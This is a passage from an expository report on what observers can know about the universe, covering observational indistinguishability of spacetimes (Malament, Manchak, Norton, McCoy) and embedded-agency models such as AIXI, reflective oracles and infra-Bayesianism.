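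Physicists do not agree that there is a paradox. *A no-go theorem for large N closed universes* (2025) gives a rigorous version of one family of arguments for the single state. *Towards a holographic description of closed universes* (2025) calls another argument "flawed" because it relies on a formula that fails in an explicit example. Most detailed calculations concern simplified universes, often with one dimension of space and a negative cosmological constant, whereas the dark energy in our universe acts like a positive constant. Ying Zhao told Quanta Magazine that she could not say with confidence that her team's proposal solves the problem.

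*Helping observers in closed universes reach their full potential* (2025) considers two observers who can never exchange signals, one inside a small closed universe and the other outside it. Earlier work had suggested that, because of this isolation, the two could disagree about whether the closed universe exists. The new analysis finds that the outside observer cannot use the proposed test to rule out the closed universe, and can describe everything equally well with or without it.

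## Whether local observation can settle the structure of the universe

We will never see what is happening now beyond our event horizon, but most people would guess that space there is much like space here. In 1977 the philosophers Clark Glymour and David Malament asked whether evidence could ever settle such questions about the universe as a whole. They found many pairs of universes that obey the same laws and give every observer the same evidence but differ in overall structure.

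In *Observationally Indistinguishable Space-times*, Malament distinguishes this problem from the more familiar one that anyone can keep a belief about the universe, whatever the evidence, by changing the rest of physics drastically enough. Glymour's examples require no such changes, because an observer who accepts all of general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, still cannot determine which of the two universes is theirs.

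Norton (2009), in *The Inductive Significance of Observationally Indistinguishable Spacetimes*, compares an observer inside the universe to an ant on an endless flat sheet of paper. If the ant can survey only the 10,000 square feet around it, it cannot tell whether the sheet continues forever or is rolled into a cylinder with a circumference of one mile. Rolling up a sheet does not stretch it, so the geometry of each small patch is the same in both cases.

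### Spacetimes and what observers can see of them

A spacetime is a model of a universe's whole history. It consists of a smooth four-dimensional set of events, M, and a metric, g, which gives the distances and times between neighbouring events. The metric also determines the paths of light, and therefore whether a signal can travel from one event to another. Two spacetimes are isometric if some smooth one-to-one matching of their events preserves the metric. Isometric spacetimes are the same for physical purposes.

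A property is local if it depends only on the immediate surroundings of each event. Formally, if every event in each of two spacetimes has a neighbourhood isometric to some region of the other, then any local property belongs to both spacetimes or to neither. Einstein's field equations are a local condition, because they relate the curvature at each event to the matter there. A global property, such as whether space is finite, depends on how all the neighbourhoods fit together. The ant's sheet and cylinder have the same local properties but different global ones.

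The observational past of an event p, written I⁻(p), contains every event from which something slower than light could reach p. Malament generously assumes that an observer at p knows everything in it. A spacetime M is then weakly observationally indistinguishable from another, M′, if

for every event p in M, there is an event p′ in M′ such that I⁻(p) and I⁻(p′) are isometric.

For every observer in M, at every moment, some observer in M′ has exactly the same past. The relation is weak because it runs in only one direction. Some observers in M′ may see things that nobody in M ever sees, but that doesn't help observers in M tell which of the two they live in.

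The definition mentions only geometry, but Malament says his main argument still works if the matching must also preserve matter and radiation. On his account, then, observing stars and galaxies would not distinguish the two universes.

### A universe that might be finite or infinite

Malament's simplest example is a universe with one dimension of space and the metric

ds² = dt² − cosh²(t) dx²

Here the scale factor is cosh t = (eᵗ + e⁻ᵗ)/2, so space shrinks until t = 0 and then expands ever faster. In units where the speed of light is 1, a light ray covers dx = dt/cosh t in a short time dt. From the infinite past to the infinite future, these steps add up to π. An observer who lived forever could therefore see no farther than π in either direction, or 2π in all.

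Suppose two universes differ only in that the spatial coordinate x runs along an infinite line in one and around a circle of circumference 2π in the other. The second is a version of de Sitter spacetime, and no observer in it can see all the way around the circle. Observers in the two universes therefore have the same evidence and cannot determine whether their space is finite.

A circle of circumference 4π or 6π would give the same evidence. Norton points out that these larger circles can contain exact duplicates of everything in the original, and that no observer could ever see the duplicates.

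Another of Malament's constructions joins patches of two kinds, A and B, into an endless row, with horizons that stop anyone from seeing parts of more than two neighbouring patches. If one row repeats the pattern AABB and another repeats AAABBB, both contain the neighbouring pairs AA, AB, BB and BA, so no observer can tell which row they are in. Even a complete list of what all the observers in a row see would be the same for both.

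### Which global properties evidence can fail to fix

Malament also examined standard global properties of spacetime and found that an observer can often establish that a property holds but not that it fails, or the reverse. For example, some spacetimes that general relativity allows permit time travel because they contain a closed causal curve, a path that always leads towards the local future but returns to the event where it started. If a universe contains such a curve, some observer has all of it in their past and can know about it, but no observer can ever be certain that a universe contains none.

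Flat spacetime with one dimension of space can be altered to allow time travel by cutting two slits in it and joining them. One slit is at t = 0 and the other at t = 1, and both run from x = 0 to x = 1. They are joined so that anything entering the later slit from below comes out of the top of the earlier one. A traveller who enters at t = 1 emerges at t = 0, and can wait and enter again. But observers who live before t = 0 have exactly the same past as observers in ordinary flat spacetime, where time travel never happens.

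A similar result holds for whether a spacetime has a Cauchy surface, which is roughly a moment of the whole universe that every particle's path crosses exactly once. This matters to Laplace's demon because every influence must register on such a surface, so a demon who knew the state there could hope to calculate everything else. Malament shows that some observer in a universe without a Cauchy surface could discover its absence, but he concludes that the inhabitants of a universe with a Cauchy surface will apparently never know for sure that it has one. In his example, spacetime is flat until t = 0 and then changes so that influences can arrive from infinitely far away in a finite time. Nobody who lives before t = 0 has any evidence of the change.

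Evidence can even fail to settle whether "past" and "future" have a consistent meaning throughout the universe. One such universe is a strip of width 2π cut from the infinite version of the de Sitter example, with its edges joined after a twist, as in a Möbius strip. Anyone who went all the way round would return with past and future exchanged, but the horizons prevent the journey, so nobody could discover the twist.

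### Manchak's theorem

Malament suspected that nearly every spacetime has a counterpart that its observers cannot distinguish from their own. He sketched a construction that takes a sequence of events whose pasts together cover all of the original spacetime, places a copy of each past in a new spacetime, and fills the gaps with anything that joins smoothly. But the filler did not have to obey the laws of physics, so a physicist could dismiss the counterpart as impossible.

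The philosopher JB Manchak removed this weakness. Manchak (2009), in *Can we know the global structure of spacetime?*, proved the following theorem:

If a spacetime M is not causally bizarre and satisfies a set C of local conditions, then there is a spacetime M′ that also satisfies C and is not isometric to M, but from which M is weakly observationally indistinguishable.

A spacetime is causally bizarre if the past of some event contains all of spacetime. That event is then in its own past, so every such spacetime allows time travel. One example is flat spacetime with time rolled into a loop. An observer there can see everything that ever happens, and the theorem does not apply.

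The proof fills the gaps on the clothesline with copies of M itself:

1. Choose events p₁, p₂, p₃ and so on whose pasts together cover M.
2. For each pᵢ, find a small region Oᵢ outside its past, with neighbouring regions in the list not overlapping. There is always room. Some event s is outside the past of pᵢ, and so is everything in the future of s, because any route from there to pᵢ would also provide a route from s.
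3. Arrange endless copies of M in the order M₁, N₁, M₂, N₂ and so on. The M copies will hold the observers' pasts, and the N copies will connect them.
4. Cut a slit, a small piece of space at a single moment, in Oᵢ in both Mᵢ and Nᵢ. Join the earlier side of each slit to the later side of the other, so that anything entering the slit in one copy comes out at the same place and time in the other. Connect Nᵢ to Mᵢ₊₁ in the same way, with slits in Oᵢ₊₁.

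The resulting chain is M′. A traveller who crosses a slit meets the same geometry as if the slit were not there, so every event in M′ has a neighbourhood identical to one in M. The rims of the slits would be exceptions, but they are not part of M′. Any local law that holds in M therefore holds throughout M′.

Every observer in M also has a match in M′. Every event q in M lies in the past of some pᵢ, so the entire past of q does too. The copy Mᵢ contains the past of pᵢ intact, because the slits in Mᵢ lie outside that past and nothing that comes through them can reach pᵢ. Yet M′ as a whole is an infinite chain of universes with passages between them.

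For example, let M be flat spacetime, let pᵢ be the event "here, in year i", and let the slits in copy Mᵢ open in year i + 1. Someone here in year 500 has a match in M₅₀₀, where the slits open in 501. By 510 that match might be looking through a passage into another universe. The observer in M still sees nothing unusual, but now has a match in M₅₁₀, where the slits open in 511. No single copy would provide a match for every date, so the chain has to be infinite.

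*Observational Indistinguishability and the Beginning of the Universe* (Linford, 2026) describes a stronger theorem that Manchak published in 2011. Removing one more event from a connecting copy gives a counterpart with no Cauchy surface, even if M has one. The counterpart also has a hole and can be extended by putting the missing event back.

Linford applies the same method to whether the universe had a beginning. In standard Big Bang models, every path into the past ends after a finite length. Linford argues that every such spacetime, unless it is causally bizarre, has an indistinguishable counterpart in which some paths do not end. He also criticises the physicists Audrey Mithani and Alexander Vilenkin's argument that the universe probably had a beginning because three popular models of an eternal universe fail. He objects that even if every known eternal model has a probability close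 to zero, eternal models nobody has thought of might together be more likely than not.

### When one observer's past is enough

The theorem leaves open the possibility that observations could settle the structure of a universe if its inhabitants made further assumptions. *Observations and predictions from past lightcones* (Lesourd, 2021) gives conditions under which they could. If space is finite and no light ray remains forever the fastest possible route between all the events along it, then some observer's past contains an entire Cauchy surface. The field equations determine the rest of the universe from the state on that surface.

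To rule out all counterparts, this observer must also assume that the true universe has no time travel, no holes and no possible extension, and that the same field equations hold throughout it. These assumptions exclude Manchak's chain, which contains infinitely many holes. But the observer cannot infer the absence of holes from the evidence, which would be the same if there were holes.

Lesourd applies the result to empty universes that have a positive cosmological constant and resemble de Sitter spacetime in the distant past and future, but are not exactly de Sitter. He acknowledges that current data do not support such a past for our universe.

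### Deduction and induction

Norton accepts the mathematics but thinks it has little to do with how scientists use evidence. The theorem shows that observers cannot deduce the structure of the universe from what they see. They also cannot deduce that energy will be conserved tomorrow, yet physicists reasonably infer that it will be. In this report's terms, the theorem concerns what records determine and leaves open what people can infer.

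Manchak's theorem defeats one kind of induction. Someone who assumes that the local laws found here hold everywhere still cannot distinguish M from the chain, because both obey those laws. But other inductions remain. Nobody has ever seen a passage to another universe, so Norton expects that nobody will. He would also choose a de Sitter universe with one copy of everything over one with 27 copies, because the first is simpler.

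He also considers flat spacetime and a version of it that stops at t = 0. Every event in either has the same past. Observers who have waited for another millisecond have always found that it came. An observer who reached the edge would cease to exist and leave no record of it, so this run of successes would be the same in both spacetimes. By the rule about prior odds, it cannot favour either, so it cannot support the seemingly natural inference that another millisecond will always come, which is true only in the full spacetime.

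The passages are different, because some observers in Manchak's chain do see them. Never having seen one might therefore be evidence against the chain. The strength of this evidence depends on the probability that an observer in the chain sees no passage. But the chain contains infinitely many places where an observer would see a passage and infinitely many where they would not, and general relativity gives no probabilities for being in either kind of place.

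Norton doubts that the inductions he recommends have a secure basis. He contrasts them with predictions about radioactive atoms. Quantum theory gives an atom a 50 per cent chance of decaying within one half-life, and so a chance of about 99.9 per cent of decaying within ten. This law justifies physicists' confidence that the atom will decay within that time. But general relativity allows many continuations of the observed past without making any of them more probable than the others.

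General principles do not settle what local observation leaves open. "What has always happened will continue to happen" would be a bad rule in a universe about to collapse, where each millisecond has followed the last until the final one. The preference for simplicity is a rule of thumb, and people disagree about what counts as simple. Physicists often assume that spacetime has no edge where it could have continued, on the grounds that there would be no reason for it to stop there. Norton points out that the same reasoning suggests all the duplicates would exist too.

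Norton calls these inductions "opaque" because nobody can see what justifies them. He still thinks it would be unreasonable to expect passages or invisible duplicates, and he leaves the conflict unresolved.

### Inference beyond the horizon

McCoy (2015), in *Prediction in general relativity*, disputes Manchak's earlier argument that genuine prediction is all but impossible in general relativity because a hole in spacetime might always appear where the predicted event should be. McCoy replies that no prediction has ever failed for this reason, which is good evidence that the next one won't.

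Nobody has observed that Einstein's equations hold beyond the horizon. Physicists infer this from nearby observations, just as they infer that matter is spread evenly there. McCoy's broader argument is that a sceptic who accepts the first inference needs some reason to reject the second. He finds no good argument that induction is safer for laws than for the arrangement of matter, even if laws are necessary and the arrangement is accidental.

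He adds that observers never have complete data even about their own past. Light scatters on its way to us and loses some of its information, so astronomers already fill gaps by inference. If they may do this for places within their past, he sees no reason to forbid it for places just outside.

This is a strong defence of ordinary predictions. McCoy expects the cosmic microwave background to look much the same in every direction tomorrow and in 1,000 years. These are real tests, because the light that arrives tomorrow will come from slightly farther away than the light that arrived today. But 1,000 years would extend our view by only about 1,000 light-years at today's scale, and it already reaches 46 billion. Success over that distance would be little evidence about the shape of the whole universe. McCoy acknowledges that Manchak has identified a real problem there, and thinks the arguments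 for assuming particular global properties "leave much to be desired".

### Whether the chain is a possible universe

Fano and Cinti (2021), in *Careful with Those Scissors, Eugene! Against the Observational Indistinguishability of Spacetimes*, argue that Manchak's spacetimes are not physically reasonable, because no physical process produced some of their features. They say that obeying the local laws everywhere is not enough to make a spacetime physically reasonable, and they propose a further condition that the chain does not meet.

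The passages do look artificial, since nothing in the history of copy M₅₀₀ causes a slit to open in year 501. But this objection is weaker against Malament's de Sitter universes, which have no slits, passages or missing events. One is a standard solution of Einstein's equations, and the other is the same solution unrolled. If a universe's overall shape had to come from a physical process, it is unclear whether either of these universes, or our own, would meet that requirement.

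In *On Feyerabend, General Relativity, and 'Unreasonable' Universes*, Manchak recommends keeping our options open about models of the universe and tries to blur the line between reasonable and unreasonable ones. Elsewhere Manchak points out that the common ban on spacetimes that could be larger depends on where one draws this line. A spacetime is "inextendible" only if no larger possible spacetime contains it, so one must first decide which larger spacetimes are possible. Manchak is right that using the ban to draw the line would be circular, but it does not follow that every model deserves equal belief.

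### The exchange of 2025

In January 2025, Manchak restated his case for general readers in *The Universe Is Unknowable from Within It*. He argues that the universe would remain unknowable even to someone who had every possible observation from every place and time. The rows of A and B patches show how this could happen, since a full list of the views does not determine how they fit together.

Philosophers debated the article in the comments on the Leiter Reports post *Philosopher JB Manchak discusses. Curious whether other philosophers of science concur?* (2025). A commenter called Tim objected that the argument sets an absurdly high standard for knowledge. He argued that no observation could refute the claim that the world came into existence three seconds ago, complete with false memories of an earlier past, yet nobody concludes that people don't know they were born. He thought the theorems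 merely restate ordinary scepticism in the mathematics of general relativity.

Manchak replied to the charge that his theorem is about mere logical consistency. He argued that even if observers assume that the laws they find locally hold everywhere, they still cannot determine the structure of the whole universe. To do so, they must assume some global property that neither their observations nor local induction from them can justify. His reply answers the charge and shows that global induction needs a separate defence, but it does not show that such induction is unreasonable.

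Another commenter, Mike, suggested an induction of intermediate strength, which assumes that every observer's past is like ours rather than that every event is like the events we observe. Manchak turned this into a definition: a property is quasi-local if the whole spacetime has it whenever every observer's past, treated as its own spacetime, has it. The absence of time travel is quasi-local, because any closed path would lie within some observer's past. The absence of holes is not quasi-local, because in the flat spacetime that stops at t = 0, each observer's past is free of holes but the whole spacetime is not.

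Nobody in the discussion knew whether having a Cauchy surface is a quasi-local property, or whether looking the same in every direction is. Manchak pointed out that even if both were, they would not be enough to settle the universe's structure, because the circular and infinite de Sitter universes differ but have both properties and give observers the same evidence.

Local structure would determine more about the whole universe if the universe were completely irregular than if it were regular. *The universe is a puzzle that fits together only one way* (Manchak, 2025) describes "Heraclitus" spacetimes, in which no two events have the same structure. Manchak (2022) showed that two such spacetimes with the same local structure must be identical, much as a jigsaw puzzle fits together in only one way if every piece has a different shape. The chain is not a Heraclitus spacetime because it contains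 exact copies.

Our universe may well contain no two regions that match exactly. A contributor to Leiter Reports (2025), following the philosopher David Wallace, finds this plausible for a typical spacetime, because matter is unevenly spread and bends spacetime around it. But an observer would need information about every region to work out the whole, and horizons keep most regions out of reach. Manchak therefore holds that even if no two regions match, observers could not determine the structure of the universe from what they can see.

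### Is the universe alike everywhere?

Cosmologists usually assume that, averaged over large enough distances, the universe is the same everywhere and in every direction. The standard model of the universe depends on this idea, called the cosmological principle, which rests partly on observation and partly on assumption.

The best evidence compares different directions in the sky. Apart from an effect of our own motion, the temperature of the microwave background is the same in every direction to about one part in 100,000. But we observe it from only one place, and a universe made of concentric shells of different densities would also look the same in every direction to an observer at the centre.

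To rule out a universe arranged in shells around us, cosmologists assume that we are not at a special place, so observers elsewhere would also see the same in all directions. Any two places must then look alike to an observer midway between them, because they are at equal distances in opposite directions. Galaxy surveys provide a partial check, but they show distant regions as they were long ago, so astronomers need a theory of how galaxies change before they can compare those regions with our own.

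Extending the principle beyond the horizon requires a further induction. McCoy regards it as the same kind of induction that extends Einstein's equations there. Norton agrees that an induction is needed, but thinks nobody can show what justifies this one.

If we grant the step, what we have accepted depends on how we read the principle. If it means that the surroundings of every event are uniform, it is a local condition, and Manchak's chain can satisfy it, because joining copies of a perfectly uniform universe by passages can leave the surroundings of each event in the chain uniform. If the principle means that the universe as a whole has the simple structure of the standard model, it excludes the chain, but only by assuming the global structure that was in question.

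Uniformity also leaves open whether space is finite. Norton mentions a cube of ordinary flat space with its opposite faces joined, so that a traveller who leaves through one face returns through the opposite one. Every small region of this cube is exactly like a small region of infinite flat space. If dark energy is constant, light from places now more than about 63 billion light-years away (the sum of the distances to the particle and event horizons) will never reach us. A cube more than about 126 billion light-years across would therefore look infinite to every observer at every time.

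Suppose the universe is a finite cube whose opposite faces are joined, so that anything leaving through one face re-enters through the other. If dark energy fades and the event horizon disappears, observers in this universe could eventually see the same galaxies in opposite directions. They would probably infer that space is finite, although an infinite universe full of exact duplicates would look the same, as Malament's discussion of phantom duplicates implies. Observers in an infinite universe without duplicates would never see a repeat, but however long they watched, they could not rule out that they lived in a cube slightly larger than the region they had seen.

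## Agents too small to model their world

Most of the limits described so far assume that the truth is among the possibilities the observer considers, which computer scientists call realizability. For example, an observer who cannot tell an infinite universe from a very large cube can still describe both. But a physical agent may be too small to store a complete description of even one possible world. When realizability fails, an agent can follow the rules of probability perfectly and still never settle on an answer.

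### AIXI

AIXI, the best-known model of an ideal learning agent, has unlimited memory and computing power. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced it in 2000. At each step, AIXI takes an action, then receives an observation and a numerical reward. It isn't given a model of its environment, so it considers every computer program that could be producing these observations and rewards.

Hutter took the starting probabilities from Ray Solomonoff, who developed a general theory of prediction in the 1960s. In Solomonoff's prior, a program ℓ bits long has weight 2^(−ℓ), which is the chance of producing it by tossing a coin for each bit. Every extra bit halves the weight, so AIXI favours simple explanations without ruling out complicated ones.

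AIXI discards a program as soon as its output differs from what AIXI has received. Suppose two programs remain, P with 10 bits and Q with 12. The odds are then 4 to 1 in favour of P. Suppose also that under P, the left button gives a reward of 1 and the right gives nothing, while under Q, the left gives nothing and the right gives 3. The expected reward is then 0.8 for the left button and 0.6 for the right, so with one step to go, AIXI presses the left button.

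Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, give the complete rule for choosing the action at step k when the last step is m:

a_k = arg max_{a_k} Σ_{o_k r_k} … max_{a_m} Σ_{o_m r_m} [r_k + … + r_m] Σ_{q: U(q, a₁…a_m) = o₁r₁…o_m r_m} 2^(−ℓ(q))

Here a, o and r are actions, observations and rewards, and U is a computer that runs the program q on the actions. The final sum adds up the weights of all the programs that would produce a given history. The earlier sums average over what AIXI might receive at each step, and each "max" is AIXI's choice of the best action once it reaches that step. The rule therefore accounts for the value of information, so AIXI may accept a smaller reward now to find out which program is right.

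AIXI can handle hidden states because a program can store variables that it never outputs. If a tiger is behind one of two doors, some programs store "left" and others "right", and AIXI's weights on them function as a belief state. But the limits on identifying hidden states still apply to AIXI. It could still fail to determine the starting state of Moore's four-state machine, and its odds between two programs that give the same output for every series of actions would never change.

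### Why AIXI is not among its own hypotheses

In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) compare AIXI to a video game player who watches the screen and presses buttons but does not live in the game. Nothing in the environment can change how AIXI chooses its actions. Even if a program represents a rock crushing the computer that AIXI runs on, the formula still has AIXI choosing the next action.

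AIXI also could not run on any computer. As in Turing's proof, for any computable predictor of 0s and 1s, someone could write a program that runs the predictor and outputs the opposite of each prediction, so the predictor gets every bit wrong. A predictor that can learn all computable sequences, as Solomonoff's can, must therefore be uncomputable. The practical obstacle is the halting problem, because some of the programs AIXI considers run forever without producing anything.

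AIXI's hypotheses are all computable, or at least computable by approximation from below, but AIXI itself is neither. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) explain in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* that AIXI's hypotheses therefore don't include an environment containing a second AIXI. If two AIXI agents play a game against each other, each assigns zero probability to the truth about its opponent, so neither is guaranteed to learn to predict the other.

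### Embedded world models

Demski and Garrabrant contrast AIXI with the agents they want to understand, which are parts of their world and smaller than it. Such an agent cannot hold an exact, detailed model of the world, let alone one of every world that might be real. The world also includes the agent, so a complete model would have to represent the agent in every detail, and that part alone would be as big as the agent.

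However, a description can be much shorter than the thing it describes. Demski and Garrabrant acknowledge that a small agent might know the exact laws of physics and the exact starting state of its world, but it could work out the consequences only very approximately.

The Game of Life, invented by the mathematician John Conway, shows how quickly the work of prediction grows. Its world is an endless grid of black and white cells, and each cell's next colour depends only on its own colour and those of its eight neighbours. The rule is short, but an agent needs the present colours of 9 cells to calculate one cell's colour one step ahead, 25 cells for two steps and 441 for ten. If the agent were a square of 10 by 10 cells, its own state ten steps later could depend on a square of 30 by 30, nine times its size.

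Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about what follows from one's own beliefs. The definition of "determine" excludes it, because an observer counts as knowing everything that follows from its record. Bayes' theorem also leaves it out, because using the theorem requires the probability of the evidence under each hypothesis. An agent that cannot calculate these probabilities does not know how much the evidence supports each hypothesis.

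Even with plenty of room for a model, an agent cannot accurately model something that reacts by doing the opposite of what the model predicts, as the lamp did with the computer's answer. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of a map of a road whose builders look at the map and deliberately build somewhere else.

People usually manage with high-level models, which describe tables and chairs instead of atoms. These models are useful, but none is exactly true, so an agent that considers only such models does not have the truth among its hypotheses.

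### When the truth is not among the hypotheses

Suppose an agent watches someone toss a fair coin but has room for only two hypotheses. One is that the coin lands heads two thirds of the time, and the other is that it lands heads one third of the time. The agent starts with even odds. Each head doubles the odds in favour of the heads-heavy hypothesis, and each tail halves them, so after H heads and T tails the odds are

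2^(H − T) to 1

With a fair coin, H − T is a random walk, which goes up or down by 1 with equal probability. It wanders arbitrarily far in both directions and returns to zero infinitely often. Whenever one side is ahead by 10, the agent is more than 99.9 per cent sure that the coin favours that side. Because the lead keeps changing, the agent keeps changing its mind forever. More evidence tends to make it more confident. After 10,000 tosses, one side is typically ahead by about 80, which gives odds of about 10²⁴ to 1 in favour of a false hypothesis.

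A statistician would notice that about half the tosses were heads and think of a third hypothesis, that the coin is fair. An agent that only applies Bayes' theorem cannot do this, because the theorem only moves probability between hypotheses the agent already has. If the agent had given the fair coin a starting probability of even one in a million, and heads and tails came up equally often, that hypothesis would become more probable than the other two after about 235 tosses. Game theorists call a positive starting probability for the truth a "grain of truth". According to a theorem by David Blackwell and Lester Dubins, which Meulemans and colleagues use throughout, an agent with a grain of truth will almost surely come to predict the whole future as well as someone who knows the true probabilities.

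Without a grain of truth, a weaker guarantee remains. The probability M(e) that the agent gives to a series of observations e is an average over its hypotheses, so it is at least π(h) × h(e), where π(h) is the starting probability of hypothesis h and h(e) is the probability that h gives to e. Taking logarithms gives

−log₂ M(e) ≤ −log₂ h(e) − log₂ π(h)

The agent's total loss, −log₂ M(e), measures how badly it predicted what happened. In the coin example, π(h) is 1/2, so over any number of tosses the agent's loss is at most one bit more than that of the better hypothesis. AIXI's loss is at most ℓ bits more than that of any program ℓ bits long, and Demski and Garrabrant point out that this holds even if the world is uncomputable.

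But the guarantee only compares the agent with its own hypotheses, which may all be poor. It also doesn't cover how well the agent acts. Suppose a bookmaker pays £1.80 for each winning £1 bet, on either heads or tails. An agent that is nearly sure the coin favours heads values a bet on heads at £1.20 and accepts. The coin is actually fair, so the bet is worth 90 pence. If the agent later decides that the coin favours tails, it loses money at the same rate by betting on tails. Demski and Garrabrant note that the known proofs that AIXI acts well all assume realizability.

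### Reflective oracles

Giving agents a grain of truth is especially difficult when their world contains other agents like them. Suppose each of two players considers a list of strategies the other might follow and works out its best response. If that response isn't on the opponent's list, the opponent can add it. But the longer list changes the opponent's beliefs, and therefore its own best response, which may be missing from the first player's list. In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer asked for a reasonably large set of strategies that contains the best responses to beliefs about that set.

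In 2015, Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano introduced reflective oracles, which made a solution possible. An oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions no computer can. Ordinarily, an oracle cannot answer questions about machines that use it, because such a machine could ask what it is about to do and then do the opposite. A reflective oracle avoids this contradiction by answering some questions at random. When asked whether the probability that a machine will output 1 is greater than p, it must answer "yes" if the probability is greater than p and "no" if it is less. If the probability is exactly p, it may answer either way.

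Suppose a machine asks an oracle whether its own probability of outputting 1 is greater than 1/2, then outputs 0 if the answer is "yes" and 1 if it is "no". If the probability were greater than 1/2, the oracle would answer "yes" and the machine would always output 0. If it were less than 1/2, the oracle would answer "no" and the machine would always output 1. Both cases are contradictory, so the probability must be exactly 1/2, with the oracle giving each answer half the time. This does not contradict Wolpert's theorem, because the oracle never correctly predicts the machine's output. It only makes the probability of each output consistent with its answers.

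AIXI's hypotheses can be extended to include machines that use a reflective oracle. A Bayesian agent can then use the oracle to choose its actions, which makes the agent one of these machines. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) proves that the extended set includes worlds containing other, equally powerful Bayesian agents.

In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025), Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues say that the 2016 research did not fully solve Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, and they supply the missing proof. Their set of strategies contains every computable strategy and the best responses to every reasonable prior over the set. In a known game that repeats forever, Bayesian players who use this set converge to an approximate Nash equilibrium, in which no player could gain more than a small amount by changing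 strategy alone. If the players do not know the game, they converge when they use Thompson sampling, in which an agent picks a hypothesis at random, weighted by probability, and acts for a while as if it were true.

Wyeth and colleagues also show that a computer can approximate their strategies with answers that get closer and closer to the right one, but nobody can tell in advance how long it must run to reach a given accuracy. Surprisingly, letting agents reason about their equals may make the ideal easier to compute than ordinary AIXI.

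Agents that use reflective oracles are still not small because, as Demski and Garrabrant point out, they need unlimited processing power and know every consequence of their beliefs. The agents must also share an oracle. When two drivers meet on a narrow road, they can consistently both keep left or both keep right, and a shared oracle selects one of these outcomes. If the drivers consulted different oracles, each could make a consistent prediction and they could still collide.

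### Agents that predict their own actions

A more direct way to put AIXI inside its world is to make it explain its own actions as well as its observations. Wyeth and Hutter study such an agent, which they call joint AIXI. It applies Solomonoff's method to a single sequence of alternating actions and observations, as if one program produced both.

Joint AIXI can provably fail to learn an extremely simple environment, in which each observation repeats the preceding action. For some sequences of actions, the probability it assigns to the next observation does not converge to 1. Ordinary AIXI does learn this environment, because it takes the actions as given and predicts only the observations.

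Wyeth and Hutter also prove that a small correction is enough to learn any deterministic environment. The correction rescales the probabilities of the possible next symbols so that they add up to 1. Without it, they can add up to less, because some programs stop producing output. Together, the two results imply that joint AIXI's mistake is repeatedly giving too much probability to there being no next observation, rather than expecting the wrong one.

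The failure requires an uncomputable sequence of actions chosen to defeat the predictor. Wyeth and Hutter consider this worst case because joint AIXI's own choices are also outside its hypotheses. They do not know whether it would choose such a sequence, so they have proved that a guarantee is missing without showing that the agent would behave badly.

Meulemans and colleagues restore the guarantee with a new kind of oracle. In their framework, each hypothesis is a "universe", a program that generates both the agent's actions and its observations. The agent predicts with a weighted average of these universes, called the reflective universal inductor. The definition is circular because the programs in the average may query the inductor itself, but Meulemans and colleagues prove that such an inductor exists. They also prove that, in any universe of this kind, the inductor's predictions almost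 surely converge to the true probabilities, even if the universe contains other agents that use the same inductor.

The inductor has two drawbacks that reflective oracles avoid. All agents must start with the same prior, and each can consult the oracle only a limited number of times per action, which also limits how many steps ahead it can plan.

An agent that predicts its own actions can treat them as evidence about what other agents will do. Describing a universe that contains two copies of a 1,000-bit program takes little more than 1,000 bits, whereas describing one that contains two unrelated programs of that length might take 2,000. Solomonoff's prior therefore gives much more weight to universes whose inhabitants resemble one another. If the agent is playing against an exact copy of itself, its decision to cooperate is evidence that the copy will cooperate too. Whether this is a good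 reason to cooperate is controversial, because the decision does not cause the copy to cooperate.

Accurate predictions do not guarantee good decisions, even when an agent's beliefs contain a grain of truth. An agent may believe that pressing a harmless button would be disastrous, and so never press it. Its predictions about the actions it does take can all be correct, and it will never discover its mistake. Meulemans and colleagues prove that for any fixed set of strategies, however bad, there are beliefs that make each strategy seem best and that experience never contradicts.

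### Infra-Bayesianism

Vanessa Kosoy and a co-author who writes as Diffractor proposed a different approach, infra-Bayesianism, in August 2020. A Bayesian hypothesis must give a probability to everything the agent might observe. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis is instead a set of probability distributions, and the agent chooses the action with the best worst case over the set.

A hypothesis can be a set of possible processes, which lets it leave most of the world undescribed. For example, it might require every second reading on an instrument to be 0 and place no restriction on the others. The set then contains every process that fits this rule, including ones far too complicated for the agent to store, but the agent needs to remember only the rule.

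Suppose the agent watching the fair coin believes only that the probability of heads is between one third and two thirds on each toss, and it judges each bet by its worst case. A £1 bet on heads that pays £1.80 could return as little as 60 pence on average, and so could the same bet on tails. The agent declines both and avoids the losses of the Bayesian that kept changing its mind. But it also declines profitable bets. A bet that paid £2.50 would return £1.25 on average because the coin is fair, but the agent would decline it because the average return could be as low as 83 pence.

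*Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) proves guarantees of this kind for an agent that repeatedly chooses between slot machines and has to learn which is best. Each machine has a set of possible payoff distributions instead of a single one. Suppose machine A pays between 0.4 and 0.9 on average and machine B between 0.5 and 0.6. B has the better worst case, so the agent's average payoff is guaranteed to approach at least 0.5. The guarantee allows the agent to settle on B even if A always pays 0.9.

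The total shortfall after N rounds grows roughly as √N in the cases the theorem covers, so a hundred times as many rounds makes the average shortfall per round about ten times smaller. The bound is not always the best possible, and it is unclear when an agent could run the method efficiently. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* left for later research the extension to reinforcement learning, where actions also change the state of the world. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) studies that setting.

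Infra-Bayesianism weakens the assumption of realizability but does not remove it. If the coin lands heads 80 per cent of the time, and that probability is outside the agent's set, the guarantee does not apply. A small agent is still more likely to satisfy this weaker assumption than to hold the exact truth. Reflective oracles keep ordinary probabilities and do not require agents to prepare for the worst, but only agents with unlimited computing power can use them fully.

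### Finite agents in an unbounded world

Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*, study agents that really are small. Their worlds resemble the Game of Life in that they are unbounded, can carry out any computation, and follow the same local rule everywhere. An agent is a finite part of such a world, with some cells for input, some for output and some for its internal state.

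They prove that if everything that affects the agent's interior passes through its input cells, the agent faces a POMDP, as did the agent that listened for the tiger. Hidden states therefore follow from the agent's place in the world, so nobody has to add them to the model by hand. They also prove that the agent's finite memory makes some patterns of behaviour impossible for it.

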